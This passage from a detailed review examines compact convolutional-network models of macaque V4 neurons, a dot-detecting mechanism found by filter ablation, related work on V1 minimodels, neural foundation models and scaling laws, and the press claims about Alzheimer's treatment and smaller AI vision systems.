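According to the preprint's methods, the neurons also share layers 4 and 5, and only the readouts differ. The shared network therefore shows that neurons with very different preferences can use the same early features, but because every readout draws on 100 maps, it does not show that each neuron needs its own narrow consolidation step.

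Cowley and colleagues infer that V4 neurons do not each need a dedicated circuit in V1 and V2. They compare the shared filters to small populations of V1 and V2 neurons, but this understates how many neurons the brain would need, because the result limits only the number of types of early neuron. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, whereas a V1 neuron has a receptive field in one fixed place. Each of ten first-layer filters fits at 45 × 45 positions in the 49-pixel-wide patch that feeds a single layer 5 value, which makes about 20,000 combinations of filter and position.

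### Finding the filters that detect dots

To see how a model specialises, the team looked through the preferred pictures of all the compact models and picked the model that most resembled a dot detector. They then tested it with drawn dots, moving a dot with a radius of 5 pixels (0.7 to 1 degree across, depending on the monkey) through 784 positions and varying the radius from 2 to 22 pixels and the number of dots from 1 to 10. The model gave its highest predictions for three or four small dots to the right of the picture's centre.

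The most obvious way to detect a dot is with a centre-surround filter, which has positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, or the reverse. The team expected such filters in the first three layers but found none. They therefore set the weights of one filter at a time to zero and measured the response to each dot size again.

They scored the change with a dot size invariance index (DSI):

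DSI = Σ (ablated − intact)² / Σ intact²

The sums run over all the dot sizes. "Intact" and "ablated" stand for the model's response before and after the ablation, each measured from its own average over all sizes. This way, a filter that only shifts every response up or down by the same amount scores 0. The following numbers are invented:

| | Tiny dot | Small dot | Large dot | DSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
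| Intact model | 20 | 80 | 20 | – |
| Without filter A | 45 | 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Without filter B | 30 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| Without filter C | 30 | 60 | 30 | 0.25 |

The intact responses average 40. They differ from that average by −20, 40 and −20, and the squares of these differences add up to 2,400. Without filter A, all three differences are 0, so the changes are as large as the original differences and the index is 1. Without filter C, the differences are half as large, so the changes are 10, −20 and 10, and their squares add up to 600, a quarter of 2,400.

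Despite its name, the index measures how much the size preference changes, not whether it disappears. It would also be 1 if an ablation doubled the preference, with responses of 0, 120 and 0. A high score therefore needs checking against the responses.

Almost all the filters in layers 1 to 3 scored below 0.5. One filter in layer 4 scored close to 1, and the preprint's plot shows that without it, the model responded about equally to dots of every size. This filter works on a combination of layer 3's maps, so the preference for small dots had to come from several layer 3 filters together.

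To find them, the team ablated the 54 filters in layer 3 one by one, each time choosing the remaining filter whose removal raised the index least. The index was still low after 40 removals. The team then examined the last 12 filters and found six that carried out a simple computation together. The other six seemed to be redundant or to have weaker effects.

This procedure may miss filters that contribute. If two filters do the same job, removing either one changes little, so the team would remove one early and find only the other among the last 12. The team also used judgement to narrow the 12 to six, and the preprint does not report whether those six could preserve the size preference without the other 48. ScienceBlog describes the same six filters in its account of the *Nature* article, so the finding seems to have survived journal review.

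### Tiny, small and large dots

Four of the six filters are excitatory. Each processes a map that is active at one of a dot's four "corners", the curved parts of its edge at the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. The other two filters are inhibitory and respond to long edges. The network adds the outputs of layer 3's filters at each position, sets negative sums to zero and passes the result to the filter in layer 4. Later stages add up the activity across positions.

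The four corners are in different places, so their signals can only meet if the filters shift them towards the middle of the dot. A filter can do this if its largest weights are off-centre. One step on layer 3's incoming maps corresponds to two pixels of the picture, so a five-by-five filter reaches four pixels in each direction. On a dot with a radius of 5 pixels, each corner is about 3.5 pixels from the centre both horizontally and vertically, which is within reach. With a radius of 15 pixels, each distance is about 10.6 pixels, which is too far. The layer sizes therefore fit the preference for small dots.

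A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how the responses come about:

| | Tiny dot | Small dot | Large dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitation from each of the four corner filters | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Positions where the excitation arrives | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Excitation at each position | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Inhibition at each position | 0 | −4 | −8 |
| Remaining activity at each position | 8 | 36 | 2 |
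| Total over all positions | 8 | 36 | 8 |

A tiny dot has too little edge to excite the corner filters much. A small dot excites all four strongly in the same place and causes little inhibition. A large dot excites them just as strongly, but in four separate places, and its long edges cause strong inhibition at each one.

The preprint attributes the weak response to large dots to both lack of overlap and inhibition. In this example, lack of overlap is not enough by itself, because without inhibition the four positions would add up to 4 × 10 = 40, as much as for the small dot. Inhibition weakens the response to the large dot because the network subtracts it at all four positions. In the real network, each layer's rescaling step can also subtract a constant, which would have a similar effect.

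The model also responds more to a few dots than to one dot or many. According to the preprint's supplement, this preference arises in layer 5 and the readout. No single filter controls it. Some layer 5 filters spread excitation widely around a group of dots, while others spread inhibition over a smaller area. Excitation and inhibition cancel in the middle, leaving an active rim around the group. With one dot, the rim is too small to produce much activity. With three dots, it fits inside the area where the readout weights are positive, and with many dots, it falls outside that area.

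The preprint's main text instead attributes most of this preference to the weights of the layer 4 filter. Either way, the preference arises after layer 3 has combined its maps, so the abstract goes too far when it suggests that the consolidation step "entirely" determines what a neuron prefers.

### Dot-preferring neurons in a monkey

A preference for dots could be a fault of the model, so the team looked for living neurons with the same preference. They chose five other compact models that resembled dot detectors and showed a monkey each model's preferred photographs, its synthesized images and a set of drawn dots. As in the earlier tests, they paired each model with the recorded neuron whose responses to other pictures it predicted best.

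Four of the five neurons responded more strongly to both the preferred photographs and the synthesized images than to random photographs. The fifth responded more strongly to the preferred photographs, but its responses to the synthesized images were, if anything, weaker than to random photographs. The compact models' general difficulty with synthesized images is at least as likely an explanation as the one Cowley and colleagues suggest, which is that the electrodes lost the neuron or the team mismatched it. In either of those cases, the preferred photographs should not have drawn stronger responses either.

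All five neurons preferred dots of a particular size, number and location. Three responded most to the tiniest dots and two to slightly larger ones. Two preferred a single dot, one preferred two dots, and two preferred three or more. This is good evidence that some V4 neurons are selective for dots, although five neurons from one session cannot show how common such neurons are.

The evidence for the six-filter mechanism is weaker. The model that the team took apart was of a neuron in another monkey, so it was not among the five. Nobody compared its predictions for drawn dots with that neuron's responses, and the model had been trained only on photographs. The mechanism also would not work unchanged for the three neurons that prefer the tiniest dots, because such dots barely excite the corner filters.

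Cowley told NPR that the dot neurons were interesting because primates are strongly drawn to eyes. The preprint suggests distant groups of objects, such as a flock of geese, as another possible reason for the neurons' preference for dots. The tests with drawn dots cannot show which explanation is right.

### Whether the brain works the same way

Cowley's study shows that very different networks can predict the same neurons' responses about equally well. The large model passes a picture through dozens of layers. A compact model has only five layers and a readout, but its predictions are only slightly less accurate. At least one of the models, and possibly both, must therefore compute the responses differently from the brain.

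The same is true of real circuits. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* describes two simulated versions of a small circuit, from work by the neuroscientist Eve Marder, that fire in the same rhythm even though their ion channels and synapses have completely different properties. Recordings from animals confirmed that circuits with different properties can produce this rhythm. According to *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, such circuits can respond very differently to disturbances. In crustaceans, extreme temperatures disrupt the rhythm in different ways in different animals.

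Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether comparing responses can identify the right model. They used artificial networks in place of the brain, so they knew the correct answer, and compared each one with six candidates, including one of the same design. Fitting a weighted sum of a candidate's activity, as researchers do with task-driven models, usually identified the right design. But for several layers in three of the networks, another design scored higher. In one case, a candidate with feedback loops best matched a purely feedforward network, which would have led a researcher to infer loops that did not exist. CKA ranked the right design first each time, but some of the others scored nearly as high.

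These conditions were easy, since there was no noise and the candidates included the right design. Han and colleagues conclude that testing a model's architecture may require evidence separate from how well it predicts responses. They did not test distilled models, but the limitation applies to the compact models too, because the evidence for them consists of responses to pictures.

Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, studied a simulated zebrafish whose wiring they knew completely. They used a language model to write and improve programs that predict the activity of 36 simulated neural units. The best programs predicted responses to familiar types of motion better than standard forecasting methods. But they failed on a type of motion left out of training, and their internal connections did not match the simulation's. When the researchers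 specified which connections exist, the same method produced a program that closely reproduced each connection's strength and whether it excites or inhibits.

Lueckmann and colleagues treat accurate predictions for an unfamiliar type of stimulus as a strong sign that a model has the right mechanism. The compact models only partly meet this standard, because they correctly predicted that synthesized images would excite the neurons but greatly overestimated how strongly.

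Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) reported a more encouraging result in *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*. They trained a three-layer network to predict the responses of the salamander retina's output cells, then compared its inner units with 43 interneurons (the cells between the light receptors and the output cells) that they had recorded in other retinas. Although the network had never trained on interneurons, its best-matching unit typically correlated with a recorded interneuron about as well as the best-matching other interneuron did. Networks that started from different random weights developed much the same units.

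Maheswaranathan and colleagues gave their network three layers to match the retina's three stages that cut off weak signals. V4 is several stages further from the eye, and Cowley's team did not design their model's five layers to match particular brain areas. The preprint describes the shared early filters as resembling V1 and V2 neurons, but does not compare them with recordings from those areas.

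Even in the retina, a fitted model can suggest the wrong mechanism. When one flash is left out of a regular series, some of the retina's output cells fire strongly at the time it was due. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) reports that researchers examined the parts of a fitted model and proposed that this response comes from several types of bipolar cell that feed the same output cell with different timing. Later work found that the key component is instead an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use.

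The explanation of the dot model may not be unique either, even as an account of the model alone. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined a small artificial network that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Four of 56 possible logical formulas for XOR could be validly mapped onto the network's parts, so complete knowledge of the network was not enough to determine which formula it used. A different analysis of the dot model could group its filters differently or give more importance to the six that the team set aside.

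The large model may also have introduced errors, because it is built on ResNet50 and supplied the compact model's training labels. If ResNet50's features, which are suited to classifying objects, misrepresent how a V4 neuron's response changes with a dot's size, the compact model will have learned a mechanism that reproduces the error.

### Testing the proposed circuit

In their *Nature* abstract, Cowley and colleagues rightly describe the dot mechanism as leading to "a testable circuit hypothesis". They make two predictions in the preprint. The first is that a dot-preferring V4 neuron should receive a precise balance of excitation from corner-detecting neurons and inhibition from neurons that detect large edges. The second is that the same V1 or V2 neuron should contribute, directly or indirectly, to several V4 neurons with different preferences.

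The easiest way to check this mechanism would be to train many compact models of the dot neuron from different random starts, which would need no new recordings. The preprint reports one compact model per neuron. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) recommends comparing models that fit equally well, and explains that disagreement is much more informative than agreement. If some equally accurate models detected dots without corner filters, the recordings could not support this mechanism over the alternatives. If the same six filters kept appearing, the support would be only slightly stronger, because all the models would still share the same design and teacher model.

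New pictures could provide a stronger test, and Han and colleagues suggest designing them so that rival architectures predict different responses. For the dot neuron, an experimenter could show four short arcs where a small dot's corners would be, leaving the middle unfilled. If the neuron combines corner signals, it should respond to the arcs almost as strongly as to a dot, and much less when they are moved apart. If it instead detects a bright centre on a dark background, the arcs should have much less effect than a dot.

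Anatomical tracing could identify the cells that connect to a dot-preferring neuron, and recordings could then show what those cells respond to. The proposed circuit needs inputs that prefer all four corner curves. Connections between visual areas are mostly excitatory, so signals from long edges would probably have to pass through inhibitory neurons within V4. Tracing only the direct inputs from V1 and V2 could miss this part of the circuit.

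A wiring diagram alone would not settle the question. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* tested simulated networks with the fly's measured wiring but random values for cell and synapse properties. These networks correctly predicted whether cells prefer light or dark, but did poorly at predicting which direction of motion they prefer. Predicting both accurately also required training the network on a visual task. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* explains that the same wiring can support many patterns of activity, but recordings from a few neurons can show which one actually occurs.

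The most direct test would be to silence particular inputs while the monkey looks at dots. If the proposed circuit is right, silencing the corner inputs should remove most of the neuron's response to small dots, and silencing the inputs that signal long edges should greatly weaken its preference for small dots over large ones. In the invented example above, removing the inhibition from the long-edge inputs raises the response to a small dot only from 36 to 40, but the response to a large dot from 8 to 40. If suppression among neighbouring V4 neurons causes the size preference instead, silencing the long-edge inputs should have much less effect.

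Cowley and colleagues used this kind of intervention in their fruit-fly study to link units in a network to real neurons. Doing the same in a monkey would be much harder, because researchers would have to silence V1 or V2 cells that prefer corners or long edges without silencing their neighbours.

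## Other visual areas, other laboratories and the case for large models

### Compact models of V1 and IT

The preprint covers only V4. In the *Nature* abstract, Cowley and colleagues also report "strong model compression" for macaque V1 and IT, and they call this compression a general computational principle of the visual cortex. The abstract gives no numbers for either area, but ScienceBlog reports that V1 needed as few as five shared filters, V4 around ten and IT sixty.

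The V4 figure matches a result in the preprint, in which a single small network with ten filters in each of its first three layers predicted all 219 neurons better than ResNet50 did. The V1 and IT figures therefore probably come from the same kind of test and count the filters in each early layer, not in the whole network. The V4 network also had two later layers of 100 filters each. If the V1 test had the same design, V1 neurons can share a handful of early features, but five filters alone are not enough to describe V1.

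If beating ResNet50 was again the threshold, the figures also depend on how well ResNet50 does in each area, and an area it predicts badly would seem to need few filters. The order of the three areas is plausible, since neurons further along the pathway respond to more complex patterns, but the figures don't show that IT is twelve times as complex as V1.

Models of neurons in three visual areas could be strongly compressed, so the V4 result is probably not specific to V4. This is weaker evidence for a general principle of the cortex, because a model of one neuron has to predict only one number. Most of what a large network computes may be irrelevant to that number, whether it comes from a neuron or an artificial unit. The evidence for a cortical principle would be stronger if models of single units in an artificial recognition network, compressed in the same way, needed many more filters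 than models of neurons do.

### Minimodels of V1

In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia built small models of V1 without distillation. They recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice. The neurons contained a protein that glows when a cell fires, and a microscope measured the glow. Each mouse saw between 32,440 and 52,868 natural images, each for 67 milliseconds. The team kept the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably to 500 test images shown ten times each. They have released the recordings.

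They started with a four-layer convolutional network that predicted all of a mouse's neurons, and removed parts of it for as long as the accuracy held up. Their score was

score = 1 − (E − N) / (V − N)

where V is the total variance of a neuron's responses, N is the part due to noise, and E is the model's mean squared error. If V is 10, N is 4 and E is 6, the model misses 2 of the 6 units of picture-driven variance and scores 0.67. Unlike the noise-corrected R² used for V4, this score also penalises predictions that are on the wrong scale, so the two are not directly comparable.

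| Model of mouse V1 | Average score |
|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | 0.31 |
| One convolutional layer | 0.61 |
| Two layers | 0.71 |
| Three layers | 0.73 |
| Four layers | 0.73 |

Models with two layers did nearly as well as models with four. On the 166 monkey V1 neurons that Cadena and colleagues had recorded for their 2019 study, both scored 0.56. The best earlier model of those neurons used five layers of a recognition network and scored 0.50.

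The team then varied the number of filters. The first layer could shrink to 16 filters with little loss, and most of these looked like small patches of stripes or spots with a contrasting surround. The second layer still needed about 320 filters as long as one network modeled all the neurons.

In the last step, Du and colleagues gave each neuron its own second layer. They fixed the 16 first-layer filters, allowed each neuron up to 64 second-layer filters, and penalized the weights that connect those filters to the predicted response. A filter that improved the prediction too little to offset the penalty got a weight of zero and dropped out. The resulting "minimodels" kept an average of 32 second-layer filters per neuron in mice and only 7 in monkeys. Their average scores were still 0.71 for mice and 0.56 for monkeys.

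Each minimodel learned from recorded responses, without using an existing recognition network or a teacher network whose errors it could reproduce. The penalty removed filters during training instead of afterwards. The minimodels' first layer came from a network trained on many neurons, but filters from a different mouse worked just as well.

Cowley's team had also tried training small networks directly on recorded responses in V4, but these failed, with a median score of 0.11. V1 may be easier to model, and the minimodels also have far fewer readout weights. They multiply together one weight per row of the picture, one per column and one per filter, so a grid of 30 by 60 positions needs 90 spatial weights instead of 1,800. The number of pictures probably matters a great deal too. The monkey V1 models trained on about 5,800 pictures, roughly three times as many as a typical V4 session supplied,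 and the mouse models trained on at least 24,000.

An experiment in V4 supports this. In *Large-scale calcium imaging reveals a systematic V4 map for encoding natural scenes*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured the activity of small patches of V4 and trained a small network directly on those measurements. With few pictures, the network did much worse than a recognition network with a fitted readout. With about 17,000 pictures, the two did about equally well, at 69% and 68% of the best achievable score. A patch averages over many cells and may be easier to predict than a single neuron, so 17,000 is only a rough guide to the number of pictures needed for single neurons.

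They also tried distillation on 100,000 photographs, with the recognition network as the teacher. They then retrained the student on the real recordings, and it reached 73%, better than its teacher. Cowley's team left out this retraining in the preprint. Adding it would require no new experiments and might recover some of the accuracy lost in compression.

Like the compact models, the minimodels are small enough to show where a property of a neuron arises. Du and colleagues asked how V1 neurons come to respond similarly to different pieces of the same texture, such as crops from one photograph of a surface. They measured this consistency after every step of each minimodel. It rose almost entirely at the readout, where the model combines different features over an area, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer as visual neuroscientists commonly expect. The team predicts that the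 inputs to a V1 neuron show little of this consistency. New sensors that reveal many of a cell's inputs at once could test this prediction.

The compact models of V4 have a similar layout, with shared early filters followed by a few combinations specific to each neuron. Two groups found this layout using different methods in different species and visual areas, which makes it less likely to be an artefact of distillation. However, both groups used convolutional networks that end in a separate readout for each neuron, a design that favours this layout.

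### How V4 groups its neurons by preference

The compact models' predictions for pairs of V4 neurons were only weakly correlated, averaging about 0.33. Taken alone, this could suggest that V4 is a collection of unrelated detectors.

Wang, Lee and colleagues found a good deal of order in V4. They placed a window 10 mm wide over the area in each of three macaques and filmed the glow of the cortex while the animals looked at 17,000 to 20,000 colour photographs. The film had a resolution of 0.1 mm, too coarse for single cells but fine enough to separate columns, the groups of similar neighbouring neurons that are 0.2 to 0.4 mm across. They then trained a network to predict the activity of each patch of cortex, and used it to pick, from 50,000 pictures, the nine that should activate each patch most strongly.

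Neighbouring patches tended to prefer similar pictures, so the surface divided into regions called domains. Some domains preferred particular colours or textures, and others preferred edges, dots, round objects or faces. The team tested the map in two of the monkeys by showing them 16 preferred pictures for each domain. The measured and predicted domains agreed 78% of the time in one animal and 87% in the other.

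Wang, Lee and colleagues then examined this map with a microscope that could distinguish single cells. Cells in the dot domain generally preferred dots, and cells in the face domain preferred faces. But individual cells were much more varied and more selective than the average of their surroundings. The researchers conclude that single neurons can distinguish finer variations of the feature their domain prefers.

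This fits the variety among the compact models. The electrodes in Cowley's arrays were 0.4 mm apart, so neighbouring electrodes often sampled different columns, and an array almost 4 mm wide could cover several domains. Even two neurons from the same domain could respond quite differently to most photographs. The grouping also makes it less of a problem if an electrode picks up two neighbouring cells. They will often have related preferences, so a model of their combined spikes will be less misleading than if the cells were unrelated.

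The dot domain is independent evidence that V4 contains dot-preferring neurons, which Cowley's team had confirmed in only five cells from one session, but it doesn't show how those neurons detect dots. The map also suggests that three small arrays could miss whole domains, so the 219 compact models may not include every kind of V4 neuron. The map covers only the surface of the cortex, and researchers still disagree about whether such domains extend through all the layers below.

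### The case for one large network

When neurons share features, a model can learn those features once and use them for every neuron. This is the main idea behind foundation models, large networks that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to new cases.

The best-known example for vision comes from mice. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one network trained on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons across eight mice and six visual areas. The mice watched videos, and the network also received their eye position, running speed and pupil size. Most of its parameters are in a core that all the neurons share. The team then froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to four new mice.

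For the new mice, networks with the shared core needed under 30 minutes of recordings to reach a noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual responses to new videos. Networks trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour.

The core also helped with stimuli that no part of the network had trained on, including still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots, noise and drifting stripes. For the stripes, a network with the core reached a correlation above 0.55 after 16 minutes of ordinary video, while separately trained networks needed more than an hour. Neuroscientists have relied on such simple stimuli for decades, so they can use a model that handles them to repeat many classical experiments on a computer.

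The compact models have no comparable record, since they greatly overestimated responses to synthesized images. But the comparison is not quite fair, because correlation ignores scale. A foundation model could also overestimate responses to drifting stripes and still get a high correlation.

The strongest argument for sharing a core comes from experiments that nobody can repeat. In the MICrONS project, researchers recorded from a mouse's visual cortex and then sliced the tissue to map its wiring with electron microscopes. Each recording provided only about 42 minutes of training data. Separately trained networks reached correlations of 0.48 to 0.65 on these recordings, while networks with the shared core reached 0.58 to 0.76. Although the mouse is dead, researchers can still show new pictures to its model neurons and compare their responses with the wiring.

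In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), one group used the foundation model to estimate how much a picture can change before each V1 neuron's response changes. Neurons that receive a connection tolerated more change than the neurons that send it. Questions like this require accurate models of many connected neurons at once. Compact models could work as well in principle, but a large model would first have to produce their training labels.

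Wang, Fahey and colleagues credit the size of their dataset for most of the improvement over earlier models. A later project separated the effects of data and model size. In *OmniMouse* (2026), Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues used recordings of 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice to train networks with between 1 million and 300 million parameters. Accuracy kept rising with more data, and the larger networks gained most from it. More parameters helped much less:

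| Parameters | Correlation, from past activity only | Correlation, from past activity and video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 5 million | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 20 million | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| 80 million | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 300 million | 0.25 | 0.34 |

These correlations look low because they compare predictions with noisy responses to single showings. With video, a network 300 times larger raised the correlation by only 0.03. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a lack of data holds such models back, even with one of the largest collections available. They also concede that large networks are hard to interpret, which limits what biologists can learn from them.

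### Whether better recognition networks predict primate neurons better

Another way to build a larger model is to enlarge the recognition network that task-driven models reuse. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained more than 600 networks of different sizes and designs on image sets ranging from one labelled picture per category to full collections of more than a million. They fitted weighted sums of each network's activity to recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and measured how closely its mistakes in identifying objects resembled those of primates.

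The average score for the four brain areas followed a curve that flattens out:

score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

Here C is the amount of computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the last term by 10^(−0.16), or about 0.69, so it removes about 31% of the remaining distance to 0.48. A network that scores 0.38 would rise to 0.41 with ten times the computation and to 0.43 with a hundred times. The curve for naming mistakes rises more slowly, and each tenfold increase removes about 13% of the remaining distance, but its limit is a perfect score of 1. Larger networks can therefore keep becoming more like primates in what they recognise after the similarity in neural activity has almost stopped increasing.

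Adding training pictures helped more than adding parameters. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the computation, the best match to the brain and behaviour would come from using about five times as many training examples and only doubling the size of the network. Size and data mattered most for the higher areas, which small networks trained on few pictures matched poorly. This agrees with the larger number of filters reported for IT.

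Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found the same levelling off in a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, which used eight sets of brain recordings from monkeys and humans. Networks of very different designs reached similar scores once they had trained on enough pictures. One of the V4 study's weaker points is that its nine rival networks all dated from 2018 or earlier, but given this result, newer recognition networks would probably not have beaten ResNet50 by much.

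The largest gains came from fitting the readout to more neural recordings, but a better readout also helped. On recordings from V1, V4 and IT in macaques, a readout that shares most of its parameters across animals had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.85, compared with 0.80 for separate weighted sums. The shared readouts were also about eleven times smaller, averaging 21 million parameters across all the datasets, compared with 230 million for the weighted sums.

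Gokce and colleagues also continued training the recognition networks on neural recordings. For one standard network, this raised the average correlation across all datasets only from 0.529 to 0.535. The gains usually carried over to datasets the network had not trained on, even those from a different recording method, but they were at most about 0.02. Cowley's large model gained much more from neural training, but only on neurons from the arrays it had trained on, and its lead over ResNet50 nearly disappeared on another laboratory's neurons.

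A network's training task may matter more than its size. In *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (2026), Kohitij Kar, one of the researchers behind the 2019 V4 study that Cowley's team re-examined, compared networks with IT activity during moving scenes. Among the video networks, predictive world models, which learn to anticipate what comes next, matched IT best. None of the networks reproduced the shift in IT from early responses that depend mostly on an object's appearance to later ones that depend increasingly on its motion. A model that predicts one spike count for a still picture can't show this shift, whatever its size.

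Similar prediction scores can also hide differences between models. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. The models differed when researchers used them to synthesize pictures meant to control the firing of a monkey's neurons precisely. Some of the levelling off may therefore come from the test rather than the models.

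### Size for training, for one neuron and for a whole area

Much of the disagreement about model size goes away once it is clear what the model is for.

How large a model is needed during training depends heavily on how much data has been recorded. Cowley's team had responses to about 2,000 pictures per neuron and needed a 60-million-parameter teacher to get an accurate small model of V4. Du and colleagues, who used several times as many pictures, needed no teacher in V1. A laboratory that wants small V4 models can therefore either build a large model first or record each neuron's responses to far more pictures. Building the large model is usually more practical, because an electrode in V4 may not stay on the same cell long enough to record the extra responses.

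Predicting a single neuron takes much less. About 12,000 parameters are enough in V4, and seven second-layer filters are enough in monkey V1. The claim in the *Nature* abstract covers only individual neurons, and the evidence supports it. But these small models are only as accurate as the best large models so far, which still fail to predict a good part of the response. That part may be harder to compute than the rest, in which case more accurate models of a single neuron will need to be larger.

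Separate small models are wasteful for modeling a whole visual area. Each of the six mice had about 2,400 usable neurons, and one network with 320 second-layer filters predicted all of them. Separate minimodels with 32 filters each would need about 77,000 filters per mouse. The gap widens with more neurons. Wang, Lee and colleagues put the number of neurons in each macaque visual area at tens of millions. Compact models for ten million neurons would have 120 billion parameters in total. OmniMouse stores only 128 numbers for each neuron, or 1.3 billion for ten million neurons, plus the shared network.

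The shared network is harder to interpret, though. Accuracy dropped when Du and colleagues applied their penalty to it so that each neuron would draw on only a few of the 320 filters. Their method can limit the total number of filters or the number each neuron uses, but not both without losing accuracy. A sensible compromise is to train a large shared model and extract a compact one for any neuron of interest, which is essentially what Cowley's team did for V4.

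Nobody yet knows how large a shared model of all of V4 would have to be. For the 219 neurons, accuracy began to level off at about 50 filters in each early layer. Repeating that test with neurons from many more domains would show whether the number is also close to 50 for all of V4 or only for the patches under three arrays.

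## What the result means for medicine and for AI

The claims about medicine and AI come from the study's publicity, and most go back to remarks Cowley made to his laboratory's press office or to NPR. Cowley and colleagues do not mention disease, energy use or AI products in their *Nature* abstract, and the preprint involves no patients, disease model or object-recognition task.

### A recreated visual system

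The caption in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's release, which says the team recreated the primate visual system, has the least support. In the radio version of NPR's story, *With help from monkeys, scientists build a leaner AI brain*, Hamilton (2026) made a weaker claim, that the model "still does most of what monkey neurons do". A median score of 0.55 supports Hamilton's claim for V4 neurons' average responses to still photographs, but not for anything else the neurons do.

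A recreated visual system would have to pass signals from area to area and end in something useful to an animal, such as recognising a face or finding food. Each compact model of V4 instead starts from the pixels and ends with one neuron's response. Cowley told Hamilton that a V4 neuron doesn't respond to a dog as such, but might respond to "a weird nose and an eyeball". Even a perfect model of V4 would therefore omit much of the processing needed for recognition, which happens in later areas.

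An easy first test would be to give the predictions of all 219 models to a simple classifier and count how many objects it identifies correctly. A high score would show that these neurons carry enough information for the task, but a low score would be harder to interpret because 219 neurons are a tiny sample of V4.

### Dots and eyes

The release links the dot-preferring neurons to faces with the line "What are eyes but dots loaded with information?" Cowley made the same connection on the radio, saying that people who see a small figure in a big scene look straight at its face and eyes. Diamond's *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*, an expanded version of the release on the website Neuroscience News, goes much further and calls the specialised neurons "the foundation of our social intelligence".

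Some details fit the idea. The recorded neurons serve peripheral vision, where a detector that draws the gaze to a face would be most useful. The team mapped the dot model's preferences with dots 0.7 to 1 degree across, which is how large a human iris (about 12 mm wide) appears from roughly 0.7 to 1 metre away. That suits a face-to-face encounter better than Cowley's example, since the irises of someone 10 metres away look about a tenth as large.

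Other details fit less well with the idea that dot-preferring neurons detect eyes. The dot model responds most to three or four dots, and only one of the five dot-preferring neurons the team confirmed in a monkey preferred two. Wang, Lee and colleagues found that V4 has separate regions that prefer faces. In the preprint, Cowley and colleagues mention eyes only as one possibility, alongside distant groups of objects.

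The release also includes a collage of birds, a cat, a donut, a rubber duck and a plush octopus. According to its caption, pictures like these strongly drove "the large AI models' responses". This looks like a misreading of the preprint, which uses nearly the same words to describe the small dot model's large responses to its preferred pictures. If so, the collage shows what the dot model prefers. Most of the things in it, though not the donut, have eyes.

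An experimenter could paint over the eyes in one copy of a photograph and over equally small dark spots elsewhere in another. If the neurons specifically detect eyes, painting over the eyes should reduce their responses much more. But this would show only what the neurons respond to. To find out what they are for, researchers would have to silence them and see whether the monkey becomes slower to look at faces.

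### Pictures as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease

Cowley told the laboratory's press office that Alzheimer's destroys synapses, the connections between neurons, and that images that make neurons communicate could "potentially rebuild synapses once thought lost to disease". The release ends with the hope that people might one day prevent or treat such diseases by looking at special pictures. The Neuroscience News version describes treating Alzheimer's this way as "the dream".

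The study supports only the first step of this idea. Pictures chosen by a model more than doubled the average firing of 78 V4 neurons in healthy monkeys. The Kempner Institute's 2026 work on controlling neurons with synthesized images is a more precise version of the same step. In both cases, researchers measured firing while a monkey looked at pictures, not any lasting change in its brain.

Several steps remain before this could become a treatment. The pictures would have to work in people, and it would be impractical to implant electrodes in every patient's visual cortex to choose them. The extra firing would have to strengthen or regrow synapses in diseased tissue, and patients would have to benefit. Alzheimer's usually damages areas involved in memory well before it damages the visual cortex, so the pictures would have to affect neurons much further along the visual pathway than V4.

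The compact models also suit the proposal poorly because each describes a single neuron. Synapses tend to strengthen when the sending and receiving cells fire together, so choosing a picture to strengthen a synapse would require models of two neurons known to be connected. Cowley's team recorded no such connections.

The release cites no trial of treatment with pictures chosen to excite particular neurons. Trials of flickering light for Alzheimer's test a different idea, because they rely on the light's rhythm, not a picture's content. In a sensible first experiment, researchers would show the chosen pictures to one group of mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition and equally bright random pictures to another, then count synapses in both groups.

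In NPR's online story, Cowley suggests, more modestly, that compact models could help scientists study what goes wrong in Alzheimer's. This is more plausible, because researchers could fit models to the same neurons as a disease progresses and see which features the neurons stop responding to. Deleting weights from an existing model would tell them little, because nobody has shown that its weights correspond to synapses.

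### Smaller and more robust AI vision

Cowley argued on NPR that if brains have less complex models than AI systems but can do more, AI could probably be smaller and still interpret images better. For example, he said, self-driving cars might run on less powerful computers and still tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag in the wind. In Carnegie Mellon's statement, Pecchia writes that the findings could make AI vision "more robust and adaptable in real-world situations".

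Each compact model predicts only one neuron's responses, so its small size doesn't mean that a model of a whole brain could be small too. Nobody knows how large a shared model of all of V4 would have to be. The compact models have also never had to distinguish pedestrians from other objects.

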